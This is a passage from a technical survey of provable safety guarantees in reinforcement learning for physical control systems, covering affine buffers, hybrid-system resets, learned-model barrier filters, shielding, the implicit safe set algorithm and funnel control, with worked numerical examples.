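Ataei and colleagues also use several convex regions to approximate a non-convex one. They leave a gap between two squares of at most ten times machine precision, the smallest relative difference the computer can represent, so the gap is little more than a border between two affine pieces. They suggest that in discrete-time reinforcement learning, the state would skip over the gap. A continuous trajectory can't skip it, but the sign conditions with δ = 0 also allow two regions to share an edge, which leaves no gap.

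Dividing a region can be useful even when it is convex. The boat above the weir had to run its engine at 2 m/s everywhere because one affine policy covered the whole river. If the designer divides the buffer in midstream, ε falls from 1 to 0.25 m/s in each half, and the repulsion condition requires 0.5 m/s at the banks and 2.5 m/s in midstream. The boat uses its engine less on average but needs a slightly stronger one. More pieces would bring the midstream requirement closer to 2 m/s, the speed of the current.

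### From separate regions to a closed-loop guarantee

Nobody seems to have published a guarantee that uses such regions for several limits with r of 2 or more. Bouvier and colleagues name this as future work, and Ataei and colleagues leave reinforcement learning for later. *CPS-Small*, CPS-VO's summary of a research project that Mehr leads from 2026 to 2028, still lists multiple constraints and higher relative degree among the project's aims. It also describes a plan to handle nonlinear limits by adding coordinates to the state. For example, if the distance to a round obstacle is an extra coordinate, a minimum distance becomes an affine constraint. But many corners of a box in the enlarged coordinates would be impossible states, as they were for the robot arm.

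When the buffers are disjoint, the missing theorem mostly follows from applying the single-limit theorem in each buffer, because the proof for one limit uses only the policy's behavior in that limit's buffer. If the policy is affine on both of the pendulum's buffers and passes the check at all 24 vertices, the single-limit theorem applies in each.

However, leaving one buffer safely doesn't ensure a safe entry into the other. Suppose the pole stops at 0.1 rad and the policy then accelerates it back at 5 rad/s². It reaches −0.1 rad at about 1.4 rad/s, but the lower buffer allows at most 1 rad/s. The upper buffer's condition doesn't limit how strongly the policy may push the pole back, and neither condition applies between the buffers. The designer must also show that the pole will slow down in time.

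### When two limits share one input

Making the buffers meet or overlap would close that gap, but then one input may have to satisfy two conditions at once. Take a car in a lane between two others that drive at constant speeds. Let y₁ be minus the gap ahead and y₂ minus the gap behind, so that both must stay below a limit. If the middle car's acceleration is u, then ÿ₁ = u and ÿ₂ = −u. With the same β for both limits and ε = 0, the dissipation conditions are

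u ≤ −βẏ₁  and  −u ≤ −βẏ₂,

or βẏ₂ ≤ u ≤ −βẏ₁. Some u satisfies both only if

ẏ₁ + ẏ₂ ≤ 0.

The sum ẏ₁ + ẏ₂ is the rear car's speed minus the front car's speed, and the middle car can't change it. If the rear car drives at 18 m/s and the front car at 20 m/s, the sum is −2 m/s. With β = 0.5 per second, the middle car can choose u from an interval 1 m/s² wide. If the rear car is faster, no u works. The constraints really do conflict in that case, because the space between the outer cars is shrinking and will eventually be too small to satisfy both.

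With a positive ε for both limits, the requirement becomes ẏ₁ + ẏ₂ ≤ −4ε/β. For a vehicle between two fixed walls, ẏ₁ + ẏ₂ is always zero, so no policy can satisfy both conditions, even where safe driving is easy. At rest in the overlap, for example, the vehicle would have to accelerate away from both walls at once.

The weaker condition with gain k solves this problem. If the distances to the two limits are d₁ and d₂, some u satisfies both conditions when

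(β + k)(ẏ₁ + ẏ₂) + 4ε ≤ kβ(d₁ + d₂).

Between fixed walls, d₁ + d₂ is the width of the corridor. For a 20-metre corridor with β and k both 0.5 per second, the right-hand side is 5 m/s², so the conditions are compatible if ε is at most 1.25 m/s², though the brakes must also be strong enough.

Limits with separate inputs don't conflict in this way. A drone with independent vertical and horizontal controls can avoid a ceiling and a wall at the same time. But the two buffers overlap in the corner, and mPOLICE can't give overlapping regions different patterns because each state has only one pattern. The designer can instead divide the L-shaped union into three rectangles that share edges and check both conditions at the vertices of the corner piece. The linear program for finding a suitable policy extends to this case, with one affine function per piece and the constraint that the functions give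 equal inputs where two pieces meet.

### Systems that jump

All the proofs so far assume that the state changes continuously. In a hybrid system, the state can also jump, as when a walking robot's foot strikes the ground and its joint speeds change instantly. *Hysteresis-Based RL* (2022) defines such a system with a differential equation that the state follows in the flow set and a reset map that replaces it with a new state in the jump set.

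*iLQR for Piecewise-Smooth Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2021) models a collision by resetting the velocity with an impact law, which is either plastic (the bodies stay in contact) or elastic (they bounce). An impact normally leaves positions unchanged, but it can still break the guarantee for a position limit. Suppose the vehicle with the 20-metre buffer backs into a bumper 10 metres from the limit and bounces forwards, towards the limit, at 80% of its previous speed. The buffer permits 5 m/s at that distance. If the vehicle hits the bumper at 8 m/s, it leaves at 6.4 m/s, which is above the sloping bound even though the vehicle satisfied that bound until the impact. If it hits at 13 m/s, it leaves at 10.4 m/s, and its 5 m/s² brakes cannot stop it within the remaining 10 metres.

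When y itself includes a velocity, a jump can carry y over the whole buffer and past the limit. Braking inside the buffer doesn't help, because the state never enters it.

### A second region before the reset

*Learning Control Policies to Provably Satisfy Hard Affine Constraints* (Shrivastava, Nagpal et al., 2026) extends POLICEd RL to black-box hybrid systems with affine reset maps. As in POLICEd RL, the policy is affine and repulsive near the limit. It is also affine and repulsive in a second region that the state passes through before a reset, which keeps the state away from places where the reset would send it past the limit. The paper gives sufficient conditions for such a policy to satisfy the constraint in closed loop.

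It is easy to see why an affine reset map helps. Write it as x⁺ = Mx + d, where x⁺ is the state just after the jump. The requirement Cx⁺ ≤ y_max is then

CMx ≤ y_max − Cd,

which is an affine limit on the state just before the jump. A buffer next to this new limit is again a polytope, so vertex checks work there too.

The new limit can have a different relative degree from the original. For the vehicle and the bumper, a speed of at most 5 m/s after the bounce requires a backing speed of at most 6.25 m/s before it. This limit has r = 1 because it constrains speed, while the position limit has r = 2. A repulsive region is therefore enough before the bumper, but the buffer near the position limit still has to dissipate speed.

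### The paddle juggler

Shrivastava and colleagues use two test systems, one of which is a paddle juggler, where a paddle keeps a ball bouncing. *Hybrid Event Shaping to Stabilize Periodic Hybrid Orbits* (2021) models the juggler with two phases, descent and ascent. The system switches to ascent when the ball hits the paddle and back to descent when the ball reaches the top of its flight.

A height limit on the ball shows why the second region is necessary. The paddle can't affect the ball in flight, so a buffer just below the ceiling would be useless, and the policy has to act before the impact. If the paddle is much heavier than the ball and the ball keeps 80% of its relative speed, the ball's upward speed after the impact is

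v⁺ = 1.8p − 0.8v,

where p is the paddle's upward speed and v the ball's velocity, negative when it falls. To stay below a ceiling 0.82 metres above the point of impact, v⁺ must be at most 4 m/s. If the ball arrives at 3 m/s, the paddle may rise at no more than 0.89 m/s.

As the ball falls, gravity makes 1.8p − 0.8v grow by 7.84 m/s every second. To stop this growth, the paddle must decelerate at at least 4.4 m/s², even with ε = 0. The sign of this acceleration agrees with a known result, recounted in *Hybrid Event Shaping*, that a juggler is stable if the paddle's acceleration at impact lies in a certain range of negative values.

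The region also has to start early enough for the paddle to slow down before impact. If it covers only the last 10 centimetres between ball and paddle, the ball crosses it in about 26 milliseconds. In that time, a deceleration of 4.4 m/s² slows the paddle by only 0.11 m/s. A paddle that is much too fast when the ball enters the region will still be too fast at impact.

To place the region, the designer must know where the jumps occur and how the constrained quantity after a jump depends on the state before it. That dependence is affine, so in n dimensions it can be determined from n + 1 well-chosen jumps without noise. Errors in this knowledge carry over directly to the placement of the region. For example, if the ball actually keeps 85% of its relative speed, the paddle moving at 0.89 m/s sends it up at 4.2 m/s, and it hits the ceiling.

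Shrivastava and colleagues compared their method with reward shaping and learned control barrier functions on the juggler and a constrained pendulum. On both systems, their method's policies always satisfied the constraints and were of higher quality than the other methods' policies.

### Jumps that aren't affine

The reset map for a foot striking the ground usually isn't affine. The joint speeds after the impact are a matrix times the speeds before it, but the matrix depends on the robot's posture, which is also part of the state. If the post-impact value of y differs from an affine function by at most a known amount, the designer can lower the limit before the reset by that amount. But as with ε, samples alone can't establish such a bound.

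*Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) samples the return map, which takes the state at one point in a repeating motion to the state at the same point in the next cycle. Each sample includes both the flow and the jump, so the reset doesn't have to be modelled separately. From these samples it computes an ellipsoid of states around the repeating motion. The method works on a compass-gait walker, a simple two-legged walking model, but its guarantee is probabilistic and covers a finite number of steps.

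Hard guarantees are possible for more general jumps when the system's equations are known. *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data* (Lindemann, Hu and colleagues, 2021) learns barrier functions for hybrid systems with known dynamics from examples of safe behaviour. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) computes the states from which a system can't avoid failure and uses them in a safety filter. In one test, the filter corrected a policy whose hops were too low to clear an obstacle. It had to act before take-off because the system has no control during flight. The computation used a grid with steps of 5 cm in position and 0.2 m/s in velocity.

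## Guarantees from a learned model or a queried simulator

POLICEd RL collects the plant data it needs before deployment, by querying the vertices of a buffer. A designer without the plant's equations can instead fit a model to data and use it in a barrier-function filter, with a margin for the model's error, or run a simulator alongside the policy and test each action there first. Both alternatives check actions one at a time, so the policy can be any network, and both may protect the plant while the policy is still learning.

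### A barrier condition with uncertain dynamics

Khojasteh, Dhiman and colleagues (2019) worked out the first option for r ≥ 2 in *Probabilistic Safety Constraints for Learned High Relative Degree System Dynamics*. Their plant is input-affine, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, with f and g unknown. They learn both functions with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted value and a standard deviation at every state. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows with distance from it. How fast it grows depends on the kernel, a function that expresses how smooth the designer expects f and g to be.

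For r = 1, the barrier condition requires c₁ ≥ 0, where

c₁ = ∇h·(f + gu) + α(h).

The gradient ∇h is known, so c₁ is a weighted sum of Gaussian quantities and is Gaussian itself. To make c₁ ≥ 0 with 99% probability, the filter requires the mean of c₁ to be at least 2.33 standard deviations above zero.

For r = 2 with linear gains, the condition becomes c₂ ≥ 0, where

c₂ = ∇(∇h·f)·(f + gu) + (k₁ + k₂)∇h·f + k₁k₂h.

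The quantity ∇h·f is Gaussian, and so is its gradient, because the derivative of a Gaussian process is another Gaussian process. But the first term multiplies that gradient by f + gu, which is also uncertain, and a product of two Gaussian quantities is generally not Gaussian. Khojasteh and colleagues can still calculate the mean and variance of c₂, though no longer its exact distribution. They therefore use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a given mean and variance. To make c₂ ≥ 0 with probability p, it is enough that

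mean(c₂) ≥ √(p/(1 − p)) · (standard deviation of c₂).

For p = 99%, the factor is 9.95, compared with 2.33 for a Gaussian. If the standard deviation is 0.3 m/s², the filter requires 3.0 m/s² of extra braking instead of 0.7 m/s².

The gradient causes a second difficulty, because a model can predict values accurately and still get the slope wrong. For example, an error that ripples with an amplitude of 0.1 m/s² and repeats every 0.3 metres has a slope of up to about 2 m/s² per metre. Each further increase in r adds another derivative of the learned functions and another product.

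For many robots, though, both difficulties disappear at r = 2, because the state includes position and velocity and the designer already knows that velocity is the derivative of position. For a position limit, ∇h·f is −ẏ, whose gradient is known exactly, so c₂ is Gaussian again and the factor drops back to 2.33. The method of Khojasteh and colleagues needs the larger factor because it learns this part of f along with the rest. At r = 3, the difficulties return because the chain also differentiates the acceleration, which depends on unknown masses and friction.

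The probability is reliable only if the prior is accurate. If the kernel has a length scale of several metres, the model will assign a very low probability to a short ramp between samples taken one metre apart, even if there is one. The probability also applies to the condition at one decision, not to a whole trajectory. For r = 1, Khojasteh and colleagues calculate how long the controller may hold an input before it has to decide again, but they leave this calculation for higher r to future work. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to stay out of a 45-degree sector while the controller tried random torques and learned the dynamics. The pendulum approached the sector and turned back, but they give no violation rate over repeated runs.

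### Learning the wind in flight

More recent work usually starts from a rough model and learns only the residual, the difference between the model and the real plant. *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2025) models a small drone as a double integrator and trains a neural network on the residual during flight. The HOCBF filter then uses the sum of the model and the network's prediction as if it were exact.

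Without a margin, this filter often failed. In simulation, the drone's target path lay inside a forbidden sphere, so the filter had to hold the drone at the surface constantly, where even a small model error can push it inside. The drone spent 47% of the time in violation when a force pulled it towards the centre, 38% when the force pushed it away and 52% when the force alternated. With a network trained beforehand, the drone avoided all violations under the two constant forces but spent 69% of the time in violation under the alternating one. In Pan and colleagues' flights past a fan, the violation rate on the windy stretches was 35% with online learning, 31% with no learning and 16% with a pre-trained network.

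*Neural Barriers*, by an overlapping group, adds a margin through conformal prediction. The controller records the model's recent errors on data the model has not yet trained on, and sets the margin to a high quantile of them, such as 90%. If the next error comes from the same distribution as the recent ones, it stays within the margin about 90% of the time. Because wind changes, the method gives newer errors more weight. The filter then requires the HOCBF condition to hold for every residual within the margin.

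With this margin, no violations occurred in simulation, even though the coverage target was only 60%. A model error does harm only when it points towards the obstacle and the drone is already at the edge of the certified set, so violations can be much rarer than errors beyond the margin. In the harder flight tests, a 38-gram drone flew a figure-eight around two obstacles in a 7.6 m/s wind, with a 90% coverage target and five trials per controller.

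| Controller | Time in violation | Average distance from the safety boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margin, no learned residual | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Older adaptive HOCBFs (two versions) | 53% | 0.06 m |
| Learned online, first model after 4 seconds of data | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Learned online, first model after 20 seconds of data | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Pre-trained on one flight | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
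| Pre-trained on two flights | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

Learning let the drone fly closer to the obstacles than the worst-case controller did, but with more constraint violations. The first row of the table is therefore the best result for a hard constraint.

The flights also used a version of the margin that the paper's theorem doesn't cover. This version approximates the true residual from differences between successive states. The theorem covers a wider margin that avoids this approximation and uses Lipschitz constants for the true residual, the learned residual and both trajectories. In the simulations with one obstacle and an alternating force, the wider margin kept the drone 2.6 metres from the obstacle on average, compared with 1.6 metres for the worst-case controller, which learned no residual.

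Even the wider margin doesn't follow from the proof as the method applies it. The proof requires a bound on the prediction error over a full unit of time, such as a second, but the method supplies the error over one sampling step, which is 0.01 seconds in the simulations. Suppose the true and learned residuals are both constant and differ by 1 m/s². The Lipschitz terms for the residuals are then all zero, the one-step velocity error is about 0.01 m/s, and the formula gives a margin of about 0.02 m/s², which is fifty times too small. In the simulations, the Lipschitz terms were large enough to hide this problem, and coverage exceeded the 60% target in every case.

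The margin also covers only the residual's value, while an HOCBF condition uses the residual's slope too. This is not a problem for the drone, because wind changes the acceleration but not the relation between position and velocity, so the slope does not appear in the condition at r = 2.

### A margin on the barrier condition itself

In *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simplify the problem in two ways. They learn a residual that is affine in the input, so the filter remains a convex program. They also apply conformal prediction to one number, the difference between the predicted and actual values of the barrier condition, instead of bounding the error in every part of the model.

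They also avoid the high-order chain by choosing a barrier function that contains speed. For a cart at position p, it is

h = 1 − p²/2.5² − ṗ²/3².

The input changes the cart's acceleration, p̈, so it directly affects ḣ. This effect vanishes when the cart is at rest, but ḣ is also zero then. On the edge of the set, a cart moving outwards must decelerate at no less than 1.44p m/s², and this minimum never exceeds 3.6 m/s².

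This curved set can be much larger than a triangular buffer. For the vehicle with 5 m/s² brakes, an ellipse that allows 10 m/s at 20 metres from the limit never requires more braking than the vehicle can produce. It contains about 83% of the approaching states from which the vehicle could still stop, compared with 53% for the triangle. POLICEd RL can't use the ellipse, because its proof requires the set to be a polytope.

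In the experiments, the controller started with the wrong cart mass, pole mass and pole length for a cart-pole, or with the wrong mass for a simulated drone in wind. Each method was trained 100 times, and a run counted as safe only if h stayed positive in every training episode.

| | No filter | Filter without margin | Filter with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 0% | 19% | 100% |
| Drone | 0% | 0% | 98% |

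The margin clearly matters here, but the guarantee is weaker than these figures suggest. Zhou and colleagues' theorem treats the 2% failure rate as a probability at every step, which ordinary conformal prediction guarantees only if the order of the data doesn't matter. They acknowledge that a learning robot easily breaks this assumption. The adaptive version they use adjusts the margin after each error, which controls the share of errors beyond the margin over a long run but not the probability at any one step.

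A margin can also fail because of how it enters the condition. *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains several input-affine models on stored data before reinforcement learning begins, then uses the average model in a barrier filter. It subtracts a multiple of the predicted noise from the next state. This is cautious for a lower limit on altitude, but for an upper limit y ≤ y_max it makes the predicted y smaller and the action look safer than it is. The noise term averages the models' own noise estimates, so the margin doesn't widen when the models disagree, even though disagreement usually indicates a lack of data. Even with a correct margin, the constraint wouldn't be hard, because the filter can relax it, with a penalty, when it finds no safe action.

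### Shielding with a backup controller

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a Gaussian process without a barrier function. The designer supplies a simple backup controller and an invariant set in which that controller keeps the plant safe. At each step, the shield predicts what would happen if the learned policy acted once and the backup controller then ran for N steps. It allows the policy's action only if the predicted states, with their uncertainty, remain safe and end inside the invariant set. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

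This check does not depend on the relative degree r. If a vehicle is going too fast to stop in time, its predicted path crosses the limit regardless of which derivative the input acts on.

If every step carries a failure probability of at most ε_t, the chance of any failure in an episode is at most the sum of these probabilities. With ε_t = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the sum is 10%. The theorem assumes a correctly calibrated model and predicted distributions that are close to Gaussian. The paper also chooses the size of its uncertainty sets from the one-dimensional normal distribution, which makes them too small in higher dimensions. In four dimensions, a set meant to miss the state with probability 0.001% misses it with probability 0.11%. The 0.001% figure is correct for a single linear limit at a single predicted step, but a check over many limits and N steps has to add up the chances for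 each limit and step.

Goodall and Belardinelli measured a safety probability of 1.000 on all ten test tasks at the end of training. Violations occurred earlier, before the model had enough data. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 observed state components, the shield overrode the policy at every step. The robot collected the full reward for staying upright but did not learn to hop. The backup controller for Hopper came from a linear approximation of the simulator's dynamics, so the designer had to query the simulator before learning could start.

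### Trying each action in a simulator

If a simulator is available, the controller can use it directly. *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2021) introduced the implicit safe set algorithm, which does this without a formula for the plant and does not require the plant to be affine in the input.

The algorithm scores states with a safety index. For a robot at distance d from an obstacle, the index is

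φ = σ + d_min^n − d^n − kḋ,

where d_min is the required distance, σ is a margin, and n and k are positive numbers that the designer chooses. States with φ ≤ 0 are acceptable. The index is low when the robot is far away or moving away, and high when it is close and approaching. Since φ contains ḋ, an input that sets acceleration acts on φ̇ directly. The distance has relative degree 2, but the index has relative degree 1.

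For a vehicle approaching a wall, with n = 1 and no margins, φ ≤ 0 means

ẏ ≤ (y_max − y)/k.

This is the sloping bound of the r = 2 buffer, with β = 1/k, and k is chosen by a similar rule. At top speed, the vehicle must be able to decelerate at ẏ_max/k, so a vehicle with 5 m/s² brakes and a top speed of 10 m/s needs k of at least 2 seconds. The designer therefore needs to know the top speed and the braking that the plant can always provide, but doesn't need the plant's equations.

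At each time step, the controller asks the simulator for the next state under the policy's proposed input. It accepts the input if

φ(next state) ≤ max(φ(current state) − η, 0),

where η is a small positive number. If the input fails, the algorithm searches outwards from it in random directions with growing steps until it finds an acceptable input, then narrows in on the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable inputs. If this search fails, a wider search over the permitted inputs looks for a safe one to start from.

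Suppose the vehicle is 10 metres from the limit at 4.9 m/s, k is 2 seconds, each time step lasts 0.1 seconds, and the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². The simulator's next state has φ = 0.7, so the input fails. The search finds that the vehicle has to brake at about 1.4 m/s² or more. With one input, the search takes about a dozen queries. Robots with many inputs need more queries because there are more directions to search.

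Zhao and colleagues prove that the acceptable set is forward invariant and that a robot starting outside it returns in finite time. The robot returns because φ falls by at least η at every step outside the set. Forward invariance requires an acceptable input at every state on the set's edge, which the rule for k ensures under several assumptions. The robot must always have enough acceleration available, and only one obstacle at a time may be close enough to matter. With two, the required accelerations could conflict, as they do for a car between two others. The original proof also assumes very short time steps. The 2025 journal version, *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adds a proof for discrete time.

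The algorithm had no constraint violations, including during training, on Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots carry out tasks among obstacles and hazardous areas. It collected 95% ± 9% of the reward that leading safe reinforcement learning methods achieved. These tests used the simulator both as the plant and as the source of the queries, so they don't measure how the algorithm performs when the plant differs from the simulator.

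### Certificates learned from samples

A designer can also use a neural network to learn the index. *SABLAS* (Qin, Sun and Fan, 2022) trains a barrier function and a policy together on a black-box plant. The training loss penalizes a barrier function that is negative at states labelled safe, positive at states labelled dangerous, or falling too fast as the plant moves.

The third penalty is difficult to use with a black box because training requires knowing how a change in the policy's control input would change the next state. SABLAS takes the next state from the real plant and its derivatives from a rough differentiable model. Errors in the model make the training direction less accurate but do not change the measured loss. In simulation, the trained policies had safety and goal-reaching rates close to 100%.

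This approach doesn't treat high relative degree separately. The network's inputs include speed as well as position, so it can learn its own version of the sloping bound or the ellipse, including shapes a designer wouldn't think of.

The barrier function theorem requires the inequalities to hold at every state in the relevant region, but training checks them only at samples. Unless a known Lipschitz constant and a dense grid extend the check to the states between samples, a learned certificate provides only a useful training signal and a statistical result. In the robot-arm comparison, PPO-Barrier, which also learns its barrier function, avoided violations in 86.2% of episodes.

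### Choosing between them

| Approach | What the designer must know or have | Safety during training | Extra work at each time step | Treatment of r ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine buffer | r, suitable coordinates, a valid ε, queries at the vertices | None | None | Sloping bounds on the derivatives |
| Barrier filter on a learned model | A rough model or a prior, and a valid error margin | Probabilistic, if the margin holds from the start | A small optimization program, plus model updates | High-order chain, or a barrier that includes speed |
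| Gaussian-process shield | A backup controller, its invariant set, a calibrated model | Probabilistic, after calibration | Prediction N steps ahead | Checks the whole predicted path |
| Implicit safe set | Top speed, available acceleration, an accurate simulator | Hard, if the simulator is exact | Repeated simulator queries | An index that combines distance and speed |
| SABLAS | Labelled states and a rough differentiable model | None | None | The network learns a combination |

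The extra computation often fits in the time available. Zhou and colleagues solve their filter's program in about 0.4 milliseconds, and the online filter of Pan and colleagues takes 1.4 to 2.4 milliseconds, both well within the 10 milliseconds available at 100 decisions a second. Training the network takes 0.6 to 1.3 seconds and runs alongside the controller, so the filter always uses a slightly old model. The implicit safe set algorithm's speed depends on the simulator's. If one simulator step takes a millisecond, a dozen queries exceed the 10-millisecond limit.

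Safety during training matters most when the policy learns on real hardware, since violations in a simulator break nothing. This limits the implicit safe set algorithm's advantage over POLICEd RL, because on a real robot the algorithm needs a simulator that predicts the robot's motion accurately. The designer could also use that simulator to train POLICEd RL's affine-buffer policy, let it violate the limit during training, and put only the checked policy on the robot. The implicit safe set algorithm is the better choice when the simulator predicts motion near the limit well but can't reproduce the task, for example because the robot has to handle soft objects. The policy then has to learn on the real robot, and the simulator can still check its control inputs.

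It also requires less of the simulator than the vertex check does, because every query starts from the robot's current state. No one has to set up the corners of a buffer, many of which may be impossible states. And it can handle round obstacles and inputs with a nonlinear effect, such as the shuttle's angle of attack, without an approximation measure.

Learned models are most useful when the plant changes. A vertex check made in still air is unreliable for a drone in a strong wind unless the designer allowed for that wind. A filter that updates its model can respond within seconds, and it learns from the states the robot visits. But its margin is based on recent errors, so a sudden gust unlike anything in the data can cause an error larger than the margin just when the drone is closest to an obstacle.

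In return, the affine buffer allows a check before deployment that covers every state in the buffer. A filter examines only the current state, so it may find that no safe input exists when it is already too late to act. For example, if the shuttle is at 50 feet, flying at 300 ft/s and descending at 100 ft/s, the implicit safe set algorithm could query every angle of attack and find none that prevents a crash. Its rule for choosing k would have excluded this state, but only if the designer already knew the available lift. The vertex check measures that lift at the corner of the buffer where the shuttle needs it most.

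## Guarantees from structural knowledge through funnel control

Funnel control relies on structural facts about the plant, such as the relative degree and the direction in which the input pushes, and on a controller that pushes harder as the constrained quantity nears its limit. Unlike every method so far, it does not need numbers that describe the plant, such as a valid ε, an error margin or the braking that is always available.

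Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, trace the method to a 2002 paper by Ilchmann, Ryan and Sangwin. The designer chooses a reference path y_ref(t) and a half-width W(t), and the controller must keep y within W of y_ref at all times. The band often narrows over time, hence the name. Let e = (y − y_ref)/W be the error as a fraction of the half-width. For r = 1 and an input that pushes y upwards, the controller is

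u = −e / (1 − e²).

The size of the input is 0.67 when the error is half the half-width, 4.7 at 90% and about 50 at 99%.

Suppose a boat has to stay within 1 metre of a buoy, and u is its velocity through the water. In a current of 2 m/s, the boat drifts downstream until u = −2 m/s, which happens 0.78 metres from the buoy. In a current of 20 m/s, it would stop drifting at 0.975 metres if its engine were powerful enough. The controller lets the error grow until the input is large enough, without ever estimating the current.

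Older adaptive controllers also raised their gain until it was large enough, but the gain could never decrease. Berger and colleagues give an example in which a bounded disturbance drives such a gain to infinity even though y tends to zero. The funnel controller's gain depends only on the present error, so it falls when the error shrinks.

A limit y ≤ y_max fits this framework if the designer places the whole band below y_max. For a robot among obstacles, a planner can supply a collision-free path, and the designer can set the band's width according to the distance to the nearest obstacle.

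### Nested errors for higher relative degree

Lanza, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *A model-free approach to control barrier functions using funnel control*, turned this controller into a barrier function for r = 1. In June 2026, Lanza and colleagues extended the result to any relative degree. Their HOCBF counterexample had ruled out the obvious extension, so they built a chain of errors instead:

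e₁ = (y − y_ref) / W₁

e_k = (y^(k−1) − y_ref^(k−1)) / W_k + e_(k−1) / (1 − ‖e_(k−1)‖²)  for k = 2, …, r.

Each derivative has its own half-width W_k. The outputs may be vectors, such as all the joint angles of an arm, in which case ‖·‖ is the vector's length. The certified set contains the states where ‖e_k‖ < 1 for every k.

For r = 2, one can read e₂ as the difference between the actual velocity and a desired velocity. The desired velocity points back towards the reference and grows without limit as the error nears the edge of the band.

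The barrier function is

b = (1 − ‖e_r‖²) / 2.

It contains y^(r−1), so the input acts on its first derivative and b is an ordinary CBF. The input's effect on b vanishes at e_r = 0, but b doesn't change there to first order, so the barrier condition holds anyway. The safe inputs are

u = −(2λ / W_r) · e_r / (1 − ‖e_r‖²),  with λ_min ≤ λ ≤ λ_max,

where the designer picks the two positive bounds on λ. Nothing in this formula comes from the plant's equations.

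For the double integrator ÿ = u with a reference of zero, W₁ = 1 metre and W₂ = 1 m/s, the errors are e₁ = y and e₂ = ẏ + y/(1 − y²). At y = 0.5 metres, the safe input depends on the speed as follows:

| Speed towards the edge | e₂ | Safe input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0.67 | −2.4λ |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.97 | about −29λ |
| 0.33 m/s | 0.997 | about −300λ |

A steady braking of 0.09 m/s² would stop the robot from 0.3 m/s in the remaining half metre. With λ = 1, the controller brakes more than 300 times as hard.

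### Why the set is invariant

The theorem covers every plant that meets the structural assumptions and starts in the certified set. If the controller always picks a safe input, and its choice varies continuously with the state, the errors stay below 1 forever and the input stays bounded.

The proof starts from the last error and works back. For r = 2 with constant half-widths, e₁/(1 − e₁²) has magnitude 1 when |e₁| = 0.618, so |e₂| < 1 can hold there only if the error is shrinking. A trajectory that starts with |e₁| < 0.618 therefore stays within 61.8% of the half-width as long as |e₂| < 1, which also keeps the speed below 2W₂.

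Because y and its derivatives are bounded, the rest of the plant's state is, by assumption, bounded too. The unknown forces therefore have an upper bound, and the input's effect on y^(r) has a positive lower bound. Neither bound has to be known. As ‖e_r‖ approaches 1, the input grows without limit and eventually outweighs the unknown forces, so ‖e_r‖ stops growing before it reaches 1.

The certified set also leaves part of the band unused. A robot at rest 0.7 metres from the reference is safe but lies outside the set, and a robot that starts nearer will never go there. Changing W₂ doesn't help, because the robot's speed is zero.

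### Finite but unknown inputs

"Bounded" in the theorem means only that some bound exists. A designer who knows that the plant is ÿ = u and keeps λ fixed can calculate the bound. In the part of the set that trajectories use, braking at 7.2 m/s² is always enough to stop |e₂| from growing, so the controller never commands more than that unless the initial state already requires it.

If the robot has an unknown mass m and an unknown force changes its acceleration by up to D, the bound becomes m(7.2 + D), with m in kilograms and u as a force in newtons. Whatever limit the designer sets, the bound for some plant in the class exceeds it. Letting λ vary makes this worse, because the error may slowly rise to a level where λ_min is just enough, and the controller may then switch to λ_max. With the range of 0.01 to 100 that Lanza and colleagues use for a robot arm, the bound grows by a factor of up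 to 10,000.

*Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (Dennstädt, 2026) lists this and sensitivity to measurement noise among the inherent weaknesses of funnel control. It adds a predictive model to the controller to reduce both.

There are two main ways to handle the input limits of real motors. *An improved input-constrained funnel controller for nonlinear systems* (2025) widens the band whenever the input reaches its limit. This is reasonable when the band sets tracking accuracy, but it doesn't work when the band represents a joint's mechanical stop, which can't move. *Learning Input-Constrained Funnel Controllers from State Trajectory Data* (2026) learns a band and a controller that respect the input limits, but it needs recorded trajectories.

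### The structural assumptions

The theorem of Lanza and colleagues assumes a plant of the form

y^(r) = f + g·u,

where f and g are unknown functions of the state. There must be as many inputs as outputs, and g must be positive definite, which means that pushing in any direction accelerates the output at least partly in that direction. A robot arm with a motor at every joint satisfies this, because g is the inverse of its mass matrix. If g is negative definite, the designer flips the sign of u.

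The shuttle fails this test because its lift isn't linear in the angle of attack. Dennstädt's version of funnel control allows inputs that act nonlinearly, but it still requires that a large enough input can outweigh everything else. The shuttle doesn't meet that requirement because its lift has a maximum.

The controller must also measure y and its first r − 1 derivatives. *Funnel control with input filter for nonlinear systems with arbitrary relative degree* (2026) replaces the measured derivatives with filter signals for ordinary funnel control, but the barrier b uses the derivatives themselves. Small measurement errors in these derivatives matter near the edge. If the robot at 0.5 metres moves at 0.3 m/s but its sensor reads 0.34 m/s, the measured e₂ is 1.007. This makes the denominator 1 − e₂² negative, and the formula returns +150λ, which pushes the robot hard towards the edge.

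For r = 1, the 2025 paper repairs the control law by replacing b in the denominator with the larger of b and a small positive number δ, so the push keeps the right direction outside the band. But the output is guaranteed to return to the band only if λ_min/δ is large enough for the plant, so the designer still needs to know something about its size.

The remaining assumption is that the internal state, the part of the state that isn't y or one of its first r − 1 derivatives, stays bounded whenever y and those derivatives do. An arm with a motor at every joint has no internal state. For the pole on the cart, the internal state is the cart's position and velocity, and the assumption fails. If the pole stands exactly upright while the cart rolls without friction, the pole needs no force to stay upright, and the cart keeps rolling forever. If the controller holds the pole at a steady 0.1 radians,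 well inside a band of 0.2, the cart accelerates at about 1 m/s². Starting from rest in the middle of the track, it passes the 0.9-metre mark after 1.35 seconds.

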